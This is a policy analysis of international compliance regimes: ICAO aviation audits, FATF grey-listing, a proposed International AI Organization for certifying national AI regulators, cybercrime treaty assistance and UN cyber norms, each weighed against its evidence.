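Auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used for those three years. Each question belongs to one element and to one of eight areas, such as pilot licensing or accident investigation. If the state cannot show enough evidence, the auditors mark the answer "not satisfactory" and issue a finding, which stays open until ICAO has seen proof of a remedy. Questions that do not apply drop out, such as those on aircraft manufacturing in a country that builds no aircraft. The result is the *effective implementation*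 score:

effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a small country, and it satisfies 455 of the remaining 700, a score of 65 per cent. The first five elements account for 500 of those questions, and the country satisfies 365 of them (73 per cent). The last three account for the other 200, and it satisfies 90 (45 per cent). The government then passes new regulations that settle 35 findings. Its overall score rises to 490 out of 700, or 70 per cent, but its score on the last three elements stays at 45 per cent because it has not inspected any more aircraft.

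The real averages have moved in much the same way. Between 2014 and 2024 the first five elements gained 9.6 percentage points on average and the last three only 3.7. In West and Central Africa the score for aviation law rose from 68 to 83 per cent, while the score for resolving safety problems rose from 29 to 36. ICAO can check a new regulation from its Montreal headquarters, whereas it generally sends people to verify practice. It calculates a separate score for the last three elements, but the single overall score hides the gap between them and the first five. The overall score also includes some noise, because some questions on the list had nothing to do with safety oversight, according to an expert review described in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*.

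### Red flags

Separately from percentage scores, ICAO declares a *significant safety concern* when a state lets someone use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a regulator that certifies airlines without checking them could receive one. According to ICAO, every member government then receives the full technical details. A concern shows that the state is not checking well enough to know whether its airlines are safe, but does not prove that any particular airline is unsafe.

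ICAO can also demand information between audits. States have signed an agreement that obliges them to answer, and a late or evasive reply can itself lead to a finding. By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 members, all except Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that by mid-2008 all ICAO members had agreed to put their safety audit results on a public website, but each chose how much to post, from a one-page chart to a complete report. Today anyone can compare states' scores by area in the viewer on ICAO's *USOAP Results* page. ICAO separately audits security against hijacking and sabotage and keeps those results confidential, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A public list of airports with poor screening would help attackers, and an AI auditor would face the same problem with any laboratory whose security was weak.

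### Other states can refuse the flights

Although ICAO cannot ground an airline, its audits matter because aviation law makes each country depend on the others' regulators. The 1944 Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, requires states to recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government that doubts another country's standards therefore has grounds to turn away that country's aircraft.

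The United States makes its own assessment through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which judges whether a country's oversight of its airlines meets ICAO's standards. It does not rate individual airlines, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. A country that fails goes into Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing American routes but cannot open new ones, the FAA said when it downgraded Costa Rica. Mexico's downgrade in 2021 also stopped US airlines from selling seats under their own names on Mexican airlines' flights, according to *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*. In the same announcement, the FAA offered Mexico experts and resources to fix the problems.

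The European Union goes further and bans airlines. The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026) reports that 154 airlines were banned in June 2026, 126 of them because of failings by the regulators of 16 countries. Being listed also hurts sales. In a survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline, although only 12 per cent check the list before they fly.

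Thailand shows how quickly an ICAO audit can make a government act. ICAO audited the country in January 2015 and raised a red flag that June, after the regulator missed a deadline to deal with the concerns. The National's *Thai airlines to boost flights after removal of safety concerns* reports that Thai airlines could not add international routes while the flag stood. The FAA also downgraded the country. The government disbanded its aviation department and created a new authority, according to FlightGlobal. It was probably responding less to the audit result itself than to the airlines' lost chance to grow in China, Japan and South Korea. The consulting arm of the British regulator helped the new authority from April 2016, according to AviationPros' *ICAO Lifts Thailand Significant Safety Concern* (2017). ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, and shares in Thai Airways jumped.

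### Eleven missions to Kyrgyzstan

When ICAO removed Thailand's red flag, five countries still had one, according to The Thaiger's *International Aviation body removes red flag for Thailand*. One was Kyrgyzstan, where a 2016 audit had found two significant safety concerns, in pilot licensing and airline operations. ICAO has a programme for such cases, No Country Left Behind, and ICAO's *Another “No Country Left Behind” success* describes what the programme did in Kyrgyzstan.

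ICAO's regional office drew up a plan with the Kyrgyz government and organised 11 missions between February 2017 and May 2019. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent experts, who trained inspectors on the job and reviewed their handbooks. Training schools in France, Britain and Singapore gave free places. The president of ICAO's governing council met the prime minister and the speaker of parliament, much as the chemical weapons secretariat builds relationships with legislators who can advance a bill. Kyrgyzstan changed its aviation law, gave the regulator more money and hired inspectors, 15 of whom received training. The regional office's own staff spent only 71 working days on the project, but this figure excludes the time of the experts lent by other countries.

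Both concerns were resolved by May 2019. ICAO reports that the country's score rose from 65.28 to 72.41 per cent, but describes this in one place as the overall score and in another as the score for the two problem areas. In neighbouring Kazakhstan, which also had safety concerns to resolve, the score rose from 64 to 74 per cent, according to Uniting Aviation's *ICAO EUR/NAT Technical Assistance Programme*. ICAO chose to publicise these cases, and it both organised the help and scored the results.

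The EU banned every Kyrgyz airline from 2006 until June 2026, seven years after ICAO had closed its concerns. By then Kyrgyzstan had scored a preliminary 85.76 per cent in a 2024 audit, according to Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan receives high rating in ICAO audit*. The ban also affected airlines that may not have deserved it. Air Manas had passed the airline industry's own safety audit by 2019 but still could not fly to Europe, because the fault lay with its regulator. This is unfair to a careful company, though it gives the company a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

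Some states are too small to run a full inspectorate. ICAO lets them delegate work to another state or to a shared regional body, but they remain responsible and still need staff of their own who can understand what the delegate tells them.

### Did the audits make flying safer?

To support its strongest claim for the audits, ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate from 1975–1999 to the growing traffic. Since the audits began in 1999, actual accidents have fallen far below the projection. But aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training also improved over those years, and ICAO itself lists technology among the causes of the decline. The audits have covered almost every country, so there is no sizeable group of unaudited states to compare with.

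Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that an earlier ICAO document found a correlation between audit scores and accident rates. Countries with good regulators also tend to have newer aircraft and better airports, so the correlation cannot show how much the regulator contributed. Yearly totals are no better a guide to this. ICAO reported in July 2026 that fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights fell from 10 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people.

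The evidence that audits change regulators is better, although mixed. The worldwide average score rose from 62.47 per cent to 68.67 per cent in the decade to 2024 and reached 69 per cent in 2025. In repeat audits over that decade, scores rose in 50, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3 points. ICAO reads this as a positive effect, but regulators also often slip back, as one would expect of an office that depends on a few trained inspectors whom airlines can hire away.

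### The grey list for money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989 without a treaty, applies a similar design to finance. Its 40 recommendations set out what governments should do about money laundering and the financing of terrorism, such as making banks identify their customers. Experts from other governments visit a country and write a *mutual evaluation*. They grade its laws against the recommendations and, separately, whether its system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", such as convictions for laundering and the confiscation of criminal money. A country with serious gaps may go on the "grey list", with an action plan to complete under closer monitoring. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against them.

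Banks do much of the enforcement of the FATF's grey list, because they treat customers in listed countries as riskier and charge them more or drop them. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were more likely than others to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF wanted, and that market pressure was an important reason. The chemical weapons secretariat has achieved less with the countries that have ignored two decades of reminders.

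According to FATF figures quoted in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The paper adds that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. This is a large caveat, because nobody knows whether criminals launder less. Critics say that governments pass the laws to get off the list and then do little with them. The FATF's 11 outcomes are meant to catch this, and an evaluator can at least count convictions.

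*Global Shell Games*, by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, reports an experiment that directly tested whether firms follow the rules in practice. The researchers posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails asking firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, although the international rules require it. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which has never been on the grey list. Havens had been under heavy pressure from blacklists, so the result suggests that pressure can change behaviour as well as laws. It also suggests that the pressure has fallen mainly on countries too weak to resist it.

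Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. A poor country must also find scarce accountants and prosecutors to work on a problem that may rank far below its others. The FATF partly accepted criticism of these burdens in October 2024, when it changed its criteria so that the least developed countries would normally stay out of the listing process unless they posed a significant risk. It also gave them two years instead of one to improve before being listed.

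### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues took aviation, shipping and the FATF as their models for an International AI Organization, or IAIO. It would certify countries, leaving each government to supervise its own companies. They limited the proposal to civilian AI and mainly to frontier models, on the view that military agreements would take longer. It would come about in stages:

1. Countries with leading AI companies set up regulators, share what they learn with other governments and lend them experts.
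2. Governments agree on minimum standards and create the IAIO to maintain them.
3. The IAIO certifies each jurisdiction that has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them, perhaps by testing outcomes as the FATF does.
4. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places, and refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them.

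Under one possible set of standards, national regulators would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and would have to describe the data, hardware and training method in advance. Firms that train such models would need the second, which would depend on their security and past conduct. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm, and would have to account for every chip they bought so that a regulator could compare the chip maker's sales with the data centre's records.

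Trade penalties are often weak because a country that cuts off a rule-breaker loses some trade itself, so each government would prefer the others to act. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, and governments would need to make a political effort to stop the penalty rather than to start it. However, this may make fewer states willing to join at the outset. If one very large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could revert to a voluntary one or collapse.

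Under the proposal, the IAIO would send experts on request to help a country build its regulator. Trager and colleagues cite the Kyrgyz case as a precedent. For countries that could not run their own regulator, the IAIO would go further than ICAO does and monitor companies directly as a service. It would do the technical work, and the home state would impose any penalties. A country with two large data centres and no AI specialists in government could join without recruiting a whole inspectorate, and would save the cost of protecting sensitive company data. Its officials would still have to act on what the IAIO found. The Kyrgyz regulator received new powers along with its new handbooks, which would have been of little use without those powers.

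### Where the aviation analogy strains

Authorities can stop an aircraft where it lands, but a model can cross a border over the internet, and a customs officer looking at a car cannot tell which model wrote its software. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to handle software. The import rule looks even harder to enforce. As more companies use AI to design goods and write code, a ban on anything with uncertified AI in its supply chain would eventually affect most trade, and governments would probably have to narrow it to AI services and a few sensitive products. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods made by a few manufacturers.

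International trade law is a lesser obstacle. World trade rules allow restrictions that protect life and health or essential security, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A scheme could be challenged if it certified friendly states and failed rival states on the same evidence.

Powerful states share an interest in preventing aircraft crashes and reducing the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Their interests in AI conflict more, and Trager and colleagues expect some governments to treat an AI inspectorate as a way to learn their rivals' secrets. Leaving inspection to the home regulator keeps most of those secrets inside the country, but setting standards can still require sensitive information. A sensible compute threshold, for example, depends on how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computation, and a company that has found a method ten times as efficient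 will not want to tell an international committee. The IAIO could limit access to a few trusted staff, as the nuclear agency does with intelligence reports, or accept a recommended standard without the technical reasons for it, which would require considerable trust from the other members.

Certification would also have to constrain powerful states. The EU could ban Kyrgyz airlines for two decades with little harm to itself, but refusing American or Chinese AI would do serious harm to almost any country, and the American and Chinese regulators matter most. The FATF's record with the United States is not encouraging. The pressure would work best on middle-sized countries that want chips and export markets, which is useful if the aim is to stop companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

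Speed is another difficulty. ICAO published its revised audit questions at the end of 2024 and began to use them in July 2025, five years after the previous edition. Trager and colleagues think a private or partly private body could revise AI standards much faster. Regulators would still need time to train their staff in the new standards, and having qualified staff is already one of the weakest elements of regulation in aviation, a far more settled field.

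The proposal offers too little evidence that the aviation model works. It cites a fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite vastly more passengers, but ICAO did not start auditing until 1999. It also cites a 2022 review of treaty research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties tied to trade are more likely to succeed. That review found that treaties *about* trade and finance tend to work and that most others do not, which is little evidence for attaching trade penalties to a safety agreement. The review does give some support to enforcement more broadly, because it was the only design choice that seemed able to improve the other treaties.

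No government has set up an IAIO, but some of its proposers have since worked on the difficult parts. Lennart Heim, with Leonie Koessler, argued in 2024 that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A certificate of the kind proposed in 2023 would show that a country had a competent regulator, but a government that wanted to break the rules could tell its regulator to ignore violations. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and others examined what rival states could check about each other's AI if they assumed that the other side would cheat. They concluded that many agreements could be verified without speculative new technology.

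## Help with carrying out the cybercrime treaties

Cybercrime treaties require a country to change its criminal law and give its police new powers. Two have drawn support from every region. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime, usually called the Hanoi Convention, in December 2024. Both concern crimes by people and companies, while separate UN talks deal with how states behave in cyberspace.

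Suppose a fraudster in one country uses an email account hosted in a second country to steal from a pensioner in a third. Police in the third country need a law that makes the fraud a crime, and a contact in the second country who can act before the email company deletes its records. That contact needs the legal power to make the company keep the records and later hand them over. Both treaties therefore list offences and police powers, and set rules for cooperation, including through a network of contact points available around the clock.

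### A committee in Strasbourg and an office in Bucharest

The members of the Budapest Convention meet in the Cybercrime Convention Committee. The committee issues guidance on how to read the treaty, assesses how members apply particular articles, and can negotiate additional protocols. In June 2025, it adopted a guidance note on Article 26, which covers information that one country's police send to another's without being asked.

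The Cybercrime Programme Office, which opened in Bucharest in 2014, provides training and helps governments draft laws. By December 2025 it had 47 staff and seven projects with a combined multi-year budget of about €40.8 million, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Joint projects with the EU account for €28.8 million of that budget, and the Council of Europe contributes a tenth of the €28.8 million. Romania provides the office space rent-free. The Council of Europe (2025) reported that, at the start of 2025, only two of the office's 39 staff held core posts and the other 37 worked on projects.

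This division separates the people who train a police force from the body that assesses its government, but the committee also depends on the office's donors. Voluntary contributions fund the Octopus Project, which helps bring members to the committee's meetings. The Council of Europe has not secured the project's funding beyond 2026. The United States, a past donor to the project, told the Council of Europe in January 2025 that it was pausing its funding, then lifted the pause in March. A government that stopped paying for training could also weaken the committee that assesses its own laws.

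Since 2014 the office has supported around 2,700 activities for some 140 countries. About 50 of these are priority countries, which can get many kinds of help, and the other 90 or so take part in some events. The office counted 294 activities for 2025, but the totals for its seven projects add up to 401, probably because several projects share an event.

Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention or asked to join may become priority countries for help, so the help also attracts members. The treaty had 41 parties in 2013 and 82 by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

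### Hungary changes its law

Hungary's recent legislation concerns the treaty's Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022. Under the protocol, investigators can ask a company in another member country directly for the name behind an account, without going through that country's authorities. A state that joins must let its own investigators make such requests and let companies on its territory answer foreign ones.

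One of the office's projects, CyberSPEX, helps EU members make these changes. It gave all 27 a template for comparing national law with the protocol, a guide to implementing the protocol, and a manual on how the protocol fits with EU rules on electronic evidence. It also wrote model forms for the requests, which the treaty committee later endorsed, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026). Officials who draft laws and practitioners who would use them compared approaches at regional meetings, including one for central and eastern Europe. In December 2025 Hungary became the first EU member to enact a law to ratify and implement the protocol, and it completed ratification in February 2026.

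The Council of Europe credits the regional meetings with speeding up national work, but does not say which Hungarian provisions changed or what its experts said about them. Hungary might well have passed the law without the project, since it has experienced legal staff and EU members were preparing for similar EU rules anyway. By June 2026 the protocol had four of the five ratifications it needs to take effect.

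Ireland has signed the Budapest Convention but not ratified it, because it still lacks a modern law on intercepting communications. In November 2025 a senior Council of Europe official and the chair of the treaty committee visited Ireland, and the office remains in contact with Irish officials about the law. The delay is unlikely to be due to a lack of legal expertise.

### How many countries have the laws

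The office rates every UN member's laws against the treaty. It calls a country's criminal law "largely in place" if it has specific provisions corresponding to most of the treaty's articles on offences. It rates police powers over electronic evidence separately. These ratings come from the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026).

| Region | States | Offences largely in place, January 2013 | Offences, December 2025 | Police powers largely in place, January 2013 | Police powers, December 2025 |
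|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 34 | 5 | 27 |
| Americas | 35 | 10 | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Asia | 42 | 13 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Europe | 48 | 38 | 46 | 31 | 37 |
| Oceania | 14 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| World | 193 | 70 | 134 | 50 | 104 |

The number of countries with the cybercrime offences largely in place has grown by about five a year, more than twice as fast as the number with all seven chemical weapons measures. The cybercrime standard is looser, since the office warns that laws it counts as "largely in place" may not fully comply with the treaty. But governments also have more reason to pass cybercrime laws, because they get police who can trace online fraud.

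Police in many countries still collect data under general search and seizure rules written for paper files. The office thinks some governments hesitate to adopt specific powers that their police could not yet use. Some bills are delayed for years or never pass, and some laws pass without the regulations needed to apply them.

The ratings are rough, and the office calls its review "cursory". It counted 39 European states with the powers in 2020 and 37 in 2025, but does not explain the fall. It does say the powers are hard to assess without a closer look, partly because some countries put them in secondary regulations. The totals also cannot show how much the help contributed, because 186 of the 193 states had taken part in at least one Council of Europe activity on cybercrime by December 2025, leaving only seven for comparison.

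### What the outside evaluation found

An outside firm, Bridges Consulting, evaluated the cybercrime work of 2018–2021 together with a programme against human trafficking. Its report, published by the Council of Europe (2023), draws on 135 interviews, four surveys and more than 300 documents. The evaluators found "unequivocal evidence" that the cybercrime work had been highly successful. They praised the Bucharest office as a centre of excellence that saved money, although staff complained that it planned too many activities.

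The detailed results are less impressive. Nine cybercrime projects with a total budget of €50.6 million led to 30 changes in legislation, four in policy and one in working practice. Some of the legislative changes may have been important, and the budgets also paid for work outside the four years. But the programme spends much of its effort training police, prosecutors and judges, so it should have more than one change in working practice to report.

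In the trafficking programme, by contrast, independent experts visit each country and publish a report on it. Over roughly the same period, the evaluators linked this monitoring to 46 changes in legislation, 38 in policy and 76 in practice across 38 countries. The evaluators counted the two programmes' results differently, and the trafficking treaty's members are almost all European, so the figures do not prove that monitoring works better than training. They do suggest that someone should check in person what officials are doing.

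The cybercrime committee issued no assessments during the period because it was busy negotiating the Second Additional Protocol. Its previous assessment, from 2017, covered the treaty's article on penalties, and it was due to resume assessments in early 2023.

The evaluators also compared 41 countries to see which combinations of conditions accompanied a change in cybercrime law. Assessment and technical help were relevant but "insufficient" on their own. Where they were under way, media coverage and a place in national policy mattered most.

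Some of the evidence for wider influence is weak. To show that the treaty had shaped political debate, the evaluators cited about 22.8 million Bing search results for "Cybercrime and Convention". They recorded one serious complaint, from digital rights groups who said that nobody had listened to them during the talks on the protocol. The evaluators recommended a regular forum with civil society.

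### What the Hanoi Convention says about help

Articles 54 to 56 of the Hanoi Convention deal with assistance. Article 54 asks members to consider giving one another as much technical help as their capacity allows, with particular attention to developing countries. The help can include drafting laws, collecting and preserving electronic evidence, using modern police equipment and preparing requests to other countries. Article 55 covers the exchange of information on cybercrime trends and methods. Article 56 encourages richer members to increase their aid and to pay into a dedicated UN account. These payments are voluntary, unlike those to the ozone treaty's fund, where each donor owes a fixed share.

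Article 57 creates a Conference of the States Parties to improve cooperation, review how members carry out the treaty and consider changes to it. Members must send the conference information on their laws and practices when it asks. The conference can decide whether to set up a review mechanism. It is due to hold its first meeting within a year after the treaty enters into force.

Under Article 58, a secretariat prepares these meetings and, on request, helps members compile the information they must provide. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime in Vienna is the secretariat. It also trains police and prosecutors through its Global Programme on Cybercrime, so it will both train officials and organise the meetings that review their governments.

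The secretariat is starting with little money. In January 2026 it could not afford interpreters for a full week of negotiations, and Vietnam paid the difference, according to Ian Tennant of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network.

Vietnam is also working with the UNODC and other partners on a cybercrime centre in Hanoi. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026) reports that the centre would offer training, knowledge sharing and practical cooperation to countries in the region. In June 2026 the centre was still a plan, and Vietnam was still writing its national programme for carrying out the treaty.

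### Three ratifications out of forty

The UN Cybercrime Convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the EU signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications by 4 December 2026. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have signed, but the United States has not. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia, which first proposed the treaty, plans to put it before its parliament with reservations by the end of 2026.

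Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam are the three states that have ratified the UN cybercrime convention, all between February and April 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists their reservations and declarations under *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar does not consider itself bound by Articles 14 to 16, which cover online child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It cites Islamic law, national legislation and social values. Vietnam declared that the treaty does not apply directly in its courts, so it needs national legislation to give the treaty effect. Help with drafting legislation therefore matters even after a country has ratified.

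The conference also has no rules of procedure. Governments met in Vienna in January 2026 to agree on them, but split over draft rules 16 and 17, which would decide how far civil society groups, companies and academics can take part. The EU, Japan and some Latin American countries wanted broad access. Russia and the African Group wanted strict vetting and the right to object to any organisation. The African Group rejected the chair's last compromise. The next formal session is due in January 2027.

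Some governments already want to add a protocol to the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the drafts they have submitted. China would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content", and would extend electronic surveillance and online undercover work. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone creates new offences. A protocol cannot be considered for adoption until the treaty has 60 parties. If Russia's draft were adopted, governments could ask for training in how to investigate "extremism".

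### The same skills can serve repression

Police who learn to recover deleted messages from a fraudster's phone can use the same skill on a journalist's. The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, rights organisations and academics, warns in *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* that governments already use cybercrime laws to expand surveillance, restrict expression and pursue critics abroad. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* reports that, during the negotiations, rights groups and companies also objected that the Hanoi Convention's offences were broad enough to cover security researchers and whistleblowers.

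The objection also concerns what counts as a serious crime. Under the Hanoi Convention, members must help one another collect electronic evidence of offences that carry a maximum sentence of four years or more. Each country sets its own sentences, so insulting the president qualifies if it carries five years in prison. Other members may refuse to help if the act is not a crime under their own law, or if they have good grounds to think the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions. This protects a dissident whose email provider is in a country willing to refuse, but not when the provider is in a country with the same kind of law or when police use the powers at home.

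The Budapest Convention has a similar problem. Most of its police powers apply to electronic evidence of any crime, although it limits the interception of messages to serious offences that each country defines.

Both treaties require safeguards on the new powers. Article 15 of the Budapest Convention requires members to have national rules that protect human rights and keep the powers proportionate. Where appropriate, these rules must include supervision by a judge or another independent body, stated grounds for using a power, and limits on its scope and duration. Article 24 of the Hanoi Convention closely follows these requirements and adds a right to an effective remedy. Under Article 6, nothing in the Hanoi Convention permits the suppression of human rights.

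In both cases, much depends on national law. The Budapest Convention has stronger backing in Europe, because people in Council of Europe countries can take a complaint to the European Court of Human Rights. But 37 of the treaty's 82 parties are outside the Council of Europe, and the court has no authority over them.

The Bucharest office also trains officials from countries that have not joined the treaty and so are not bound by Article 15. Its project for North Africa and the Middle East has eight partners, of which only Morocco and Tunisia are parties to the treaty. In 2025 the office trained police from Algeria, Egypt and Morocco to investigate the online sexual exploitation of children. Few people would object to that purpose, but some of the forensic methods have other uses.

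Defenders of the Hanoi Convention point out that it is much narrower than the treaty Russia asked for, which would have covered "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities". According to an EU text reproduced by EU Monitor, common rules create a basis for cooperation with many countries that have no agreement with the EU or its members, while respecting EU law and values. The Council of Europe took part in the negotiations to secure minimum safeguards and believes it succeeded, though it concedes that they remain difficult to apply.

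Another reply is that police will collect data whether or not anyone helps them. In a country that relies on general search powers, a specific law can at least specify who must approve a search and how long it can last. The Bucharest office trains judges as well as police, and has trained defence lawyers in Moldova. The work also helps victims. In 2025 the office supported an operation in Asia that examined more than 33,000 images and videos and identified or prioritised cases involving 136 children and 70 suspects.

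This defence is convincing where judges are independent. Where judges approve whatever the police request, a well-drafted law changes little, but the police can still use their forensic training. The risk therefore depends on the recipient and the type of help. Advice on a bill can add safeguards and gives critics a text to examine, whereas training a political police unit in phone forensics does neither.

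### What a review could check

No body under either treaty tracks how officers use what they have learned. The Bucharest office's annual report gives the number of events, people trained and new laws, but not how often trained officers later sought someone's data or for what kind of offence. The treaty committee assesses how governments apply particular articles, which can reveal a missing safeguard but not the misuse of a lawful power.

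Members of the Hanoi Convention have to supply information on their practices as well as their laws, so its conference could also request yearly figures on the number of interception orders, the offences behind them and the share that judges refused. A country where judges refuse none, or where most orders concern speech, would at least have to answer questions. But governments would supply the figures themselves, and the figures would leave out interception by security services that work outside the courts.

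Outside groups could fill some of these gaps, because a journalist's lawyers or colleagues are more likely than a foreign diplomat to learn that police have searched the journalist's phone. Some proposals for the rules of procedure would restrict what such groups can say about particular countries. Tennant says that the exclusion of outsiders from working groups is one of the main reasons the review of the older UN treaty on organised crime is failing. His organisation wants access to these meetings, so it stands to gain from this argument, but it is hard to see who else would raise such cases.

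Legal action between states is unlikely to help. The Hanoi Convention allows a member to take an unresolved dispute to the International Court of Justice, but it lets states opt out, and Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have done so. Safeguards would therefore have to come from the donors and training offices that provide the help. They can ask which unit an officer comes from, favour courses for judges, and stop working with a force that has used its training against critics.

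## UN support for rules on state conduct in cyberspace

The cybercrime treaties cover the actions of people and companies, but governments also break into computers. The UN's main rules for governments are eleven voluntary norms that experts from 20 countries agreed on in 2015. The General Assembly then called on all UN members to be guided by them. States do not sign or ratify the norms, and no inspector checks compliance.

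Under three of the norms, a government should not:

- knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace
- break international law by deliberately damaging critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems
- attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or use its own team to attack others

The other eight ask it to:

- cooperate with other states to make cyberspace more stable
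- weigh all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible
- help other states pursue criminals and terrorists
- respect human rights online
- protect its own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack
- keep supply chains secure and curb the spread of malicious tools
- report software flaws responsibly

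### What one norm requires

Under the norm on territory, a government should act once it knows that attackers are using a rented server in its country to shut down a hospital's computers in another.

When a hospital is attacked from a server in another country, its government first needs someone to notify, so the other government must have named a contact point and made sure that someone monitors its messages. A computer security response team there then has to confirm that the attack comes from that server and find the company that rents it out. The authorities need a law that lets them order the company to disconnect the server and keep its records. They also need a procedure that sets out who may reply to the hospital's government and what they may share.

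Another group of government experts said in 2021 that a state need not monitor all the network traffic on its territory. Once it learns of an attack, it should take reasonable steps, and it can ask others for help if it lacks the means. A state can acknowledge that it has been notified of an attack without accepting the accusation.

The word "knowingly" weakens the norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts. A government without a response team learns little about what happens on its networks, so it can truthfully say it did not know about an attack. Training and equipment can fix that, but they make no difference if a government hired the attackers and leaves the attackers' server running despite having an excellent response team.

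The 2015 experts recognised that developing countries might be unable to carry out the norms until they had adequate capacity (Makumane and Martynova, *Capacity-building*, 2026). Several governments have since proposed listing the capacities that each norm requires.

### The contact directory

UNODA runs the most developed support tool, a worldwide directory of contact points in which a government can name both a diplomatic and a technical contact. UNODA invited nominations in January 2024, and 92 states had named a contact when the directory opened that May, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026). Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* later reported that most states had named one. Kiribati and Nauru were still completing their registration in July 2026.

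UNODA tests the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It ran the first of these "ping" tests in June 2024. A prompt reply shows that someone reads the inbox, but that person may not have the power to get a server disconnected. In March 2025, UNODA held a simulation exercise with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the International Telecommunication Union. Canada has backed plans for another exercise in autumn 2026.

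Small states worry about the workload. Kiribati told the July 2026 plenary that each message it receives takes up the time of the small team that also defends its networks, a United Nations transcript shows. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Vanuatu said a handful of its officials must run several such channels at once, including the separate round-the-clock network under the UN cybercrime treaty. Australia warned against overwhelming contact points with requests. None of these countries said who, if anyone, had misused the directory.

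The directory is most useful when both governments want to stop an attack. Britain said that a victim might choose not to use it if the attack was clearly part of a state's deliberate campaign. South Africa encouraged governments to share examples of help they had received through the directory. Such examples would be better evidence of its value than the tests, which mainly show that UNODA can reach the contacts.

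### A checklist, a survey and a planned portal

A voluntary checklist sets out practical steps for each norm, and governments can use it to find gaps in their laws and institutions. Its status is disputed, and the EU wants the new forum to improve the checklist. Kuwait has proposed a digital version that would let governments track their progress and, if they wish, share the obstacles they meet.

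UNIDIR, which relies mainly on voluntary contributions, also runs an online survey of what governments have done about the norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. Canada has published its answers on UNIDIR's website. The survey resembles the 1540 matrix, except that governments fill it in themselves.

The planned Global ICT Security Cooperation and Capacity-Building Portal (ICT stands for information and communications technology) grew out of an Indian proposal. In 2024 governments agreed that the portal would start as the new forum's official website and gain functions over time. The EU would like it to include the contact directory, and others want a catalogue that helps states find assistance. In July 2026 South Africa was still looking forward to the portal's establishment.

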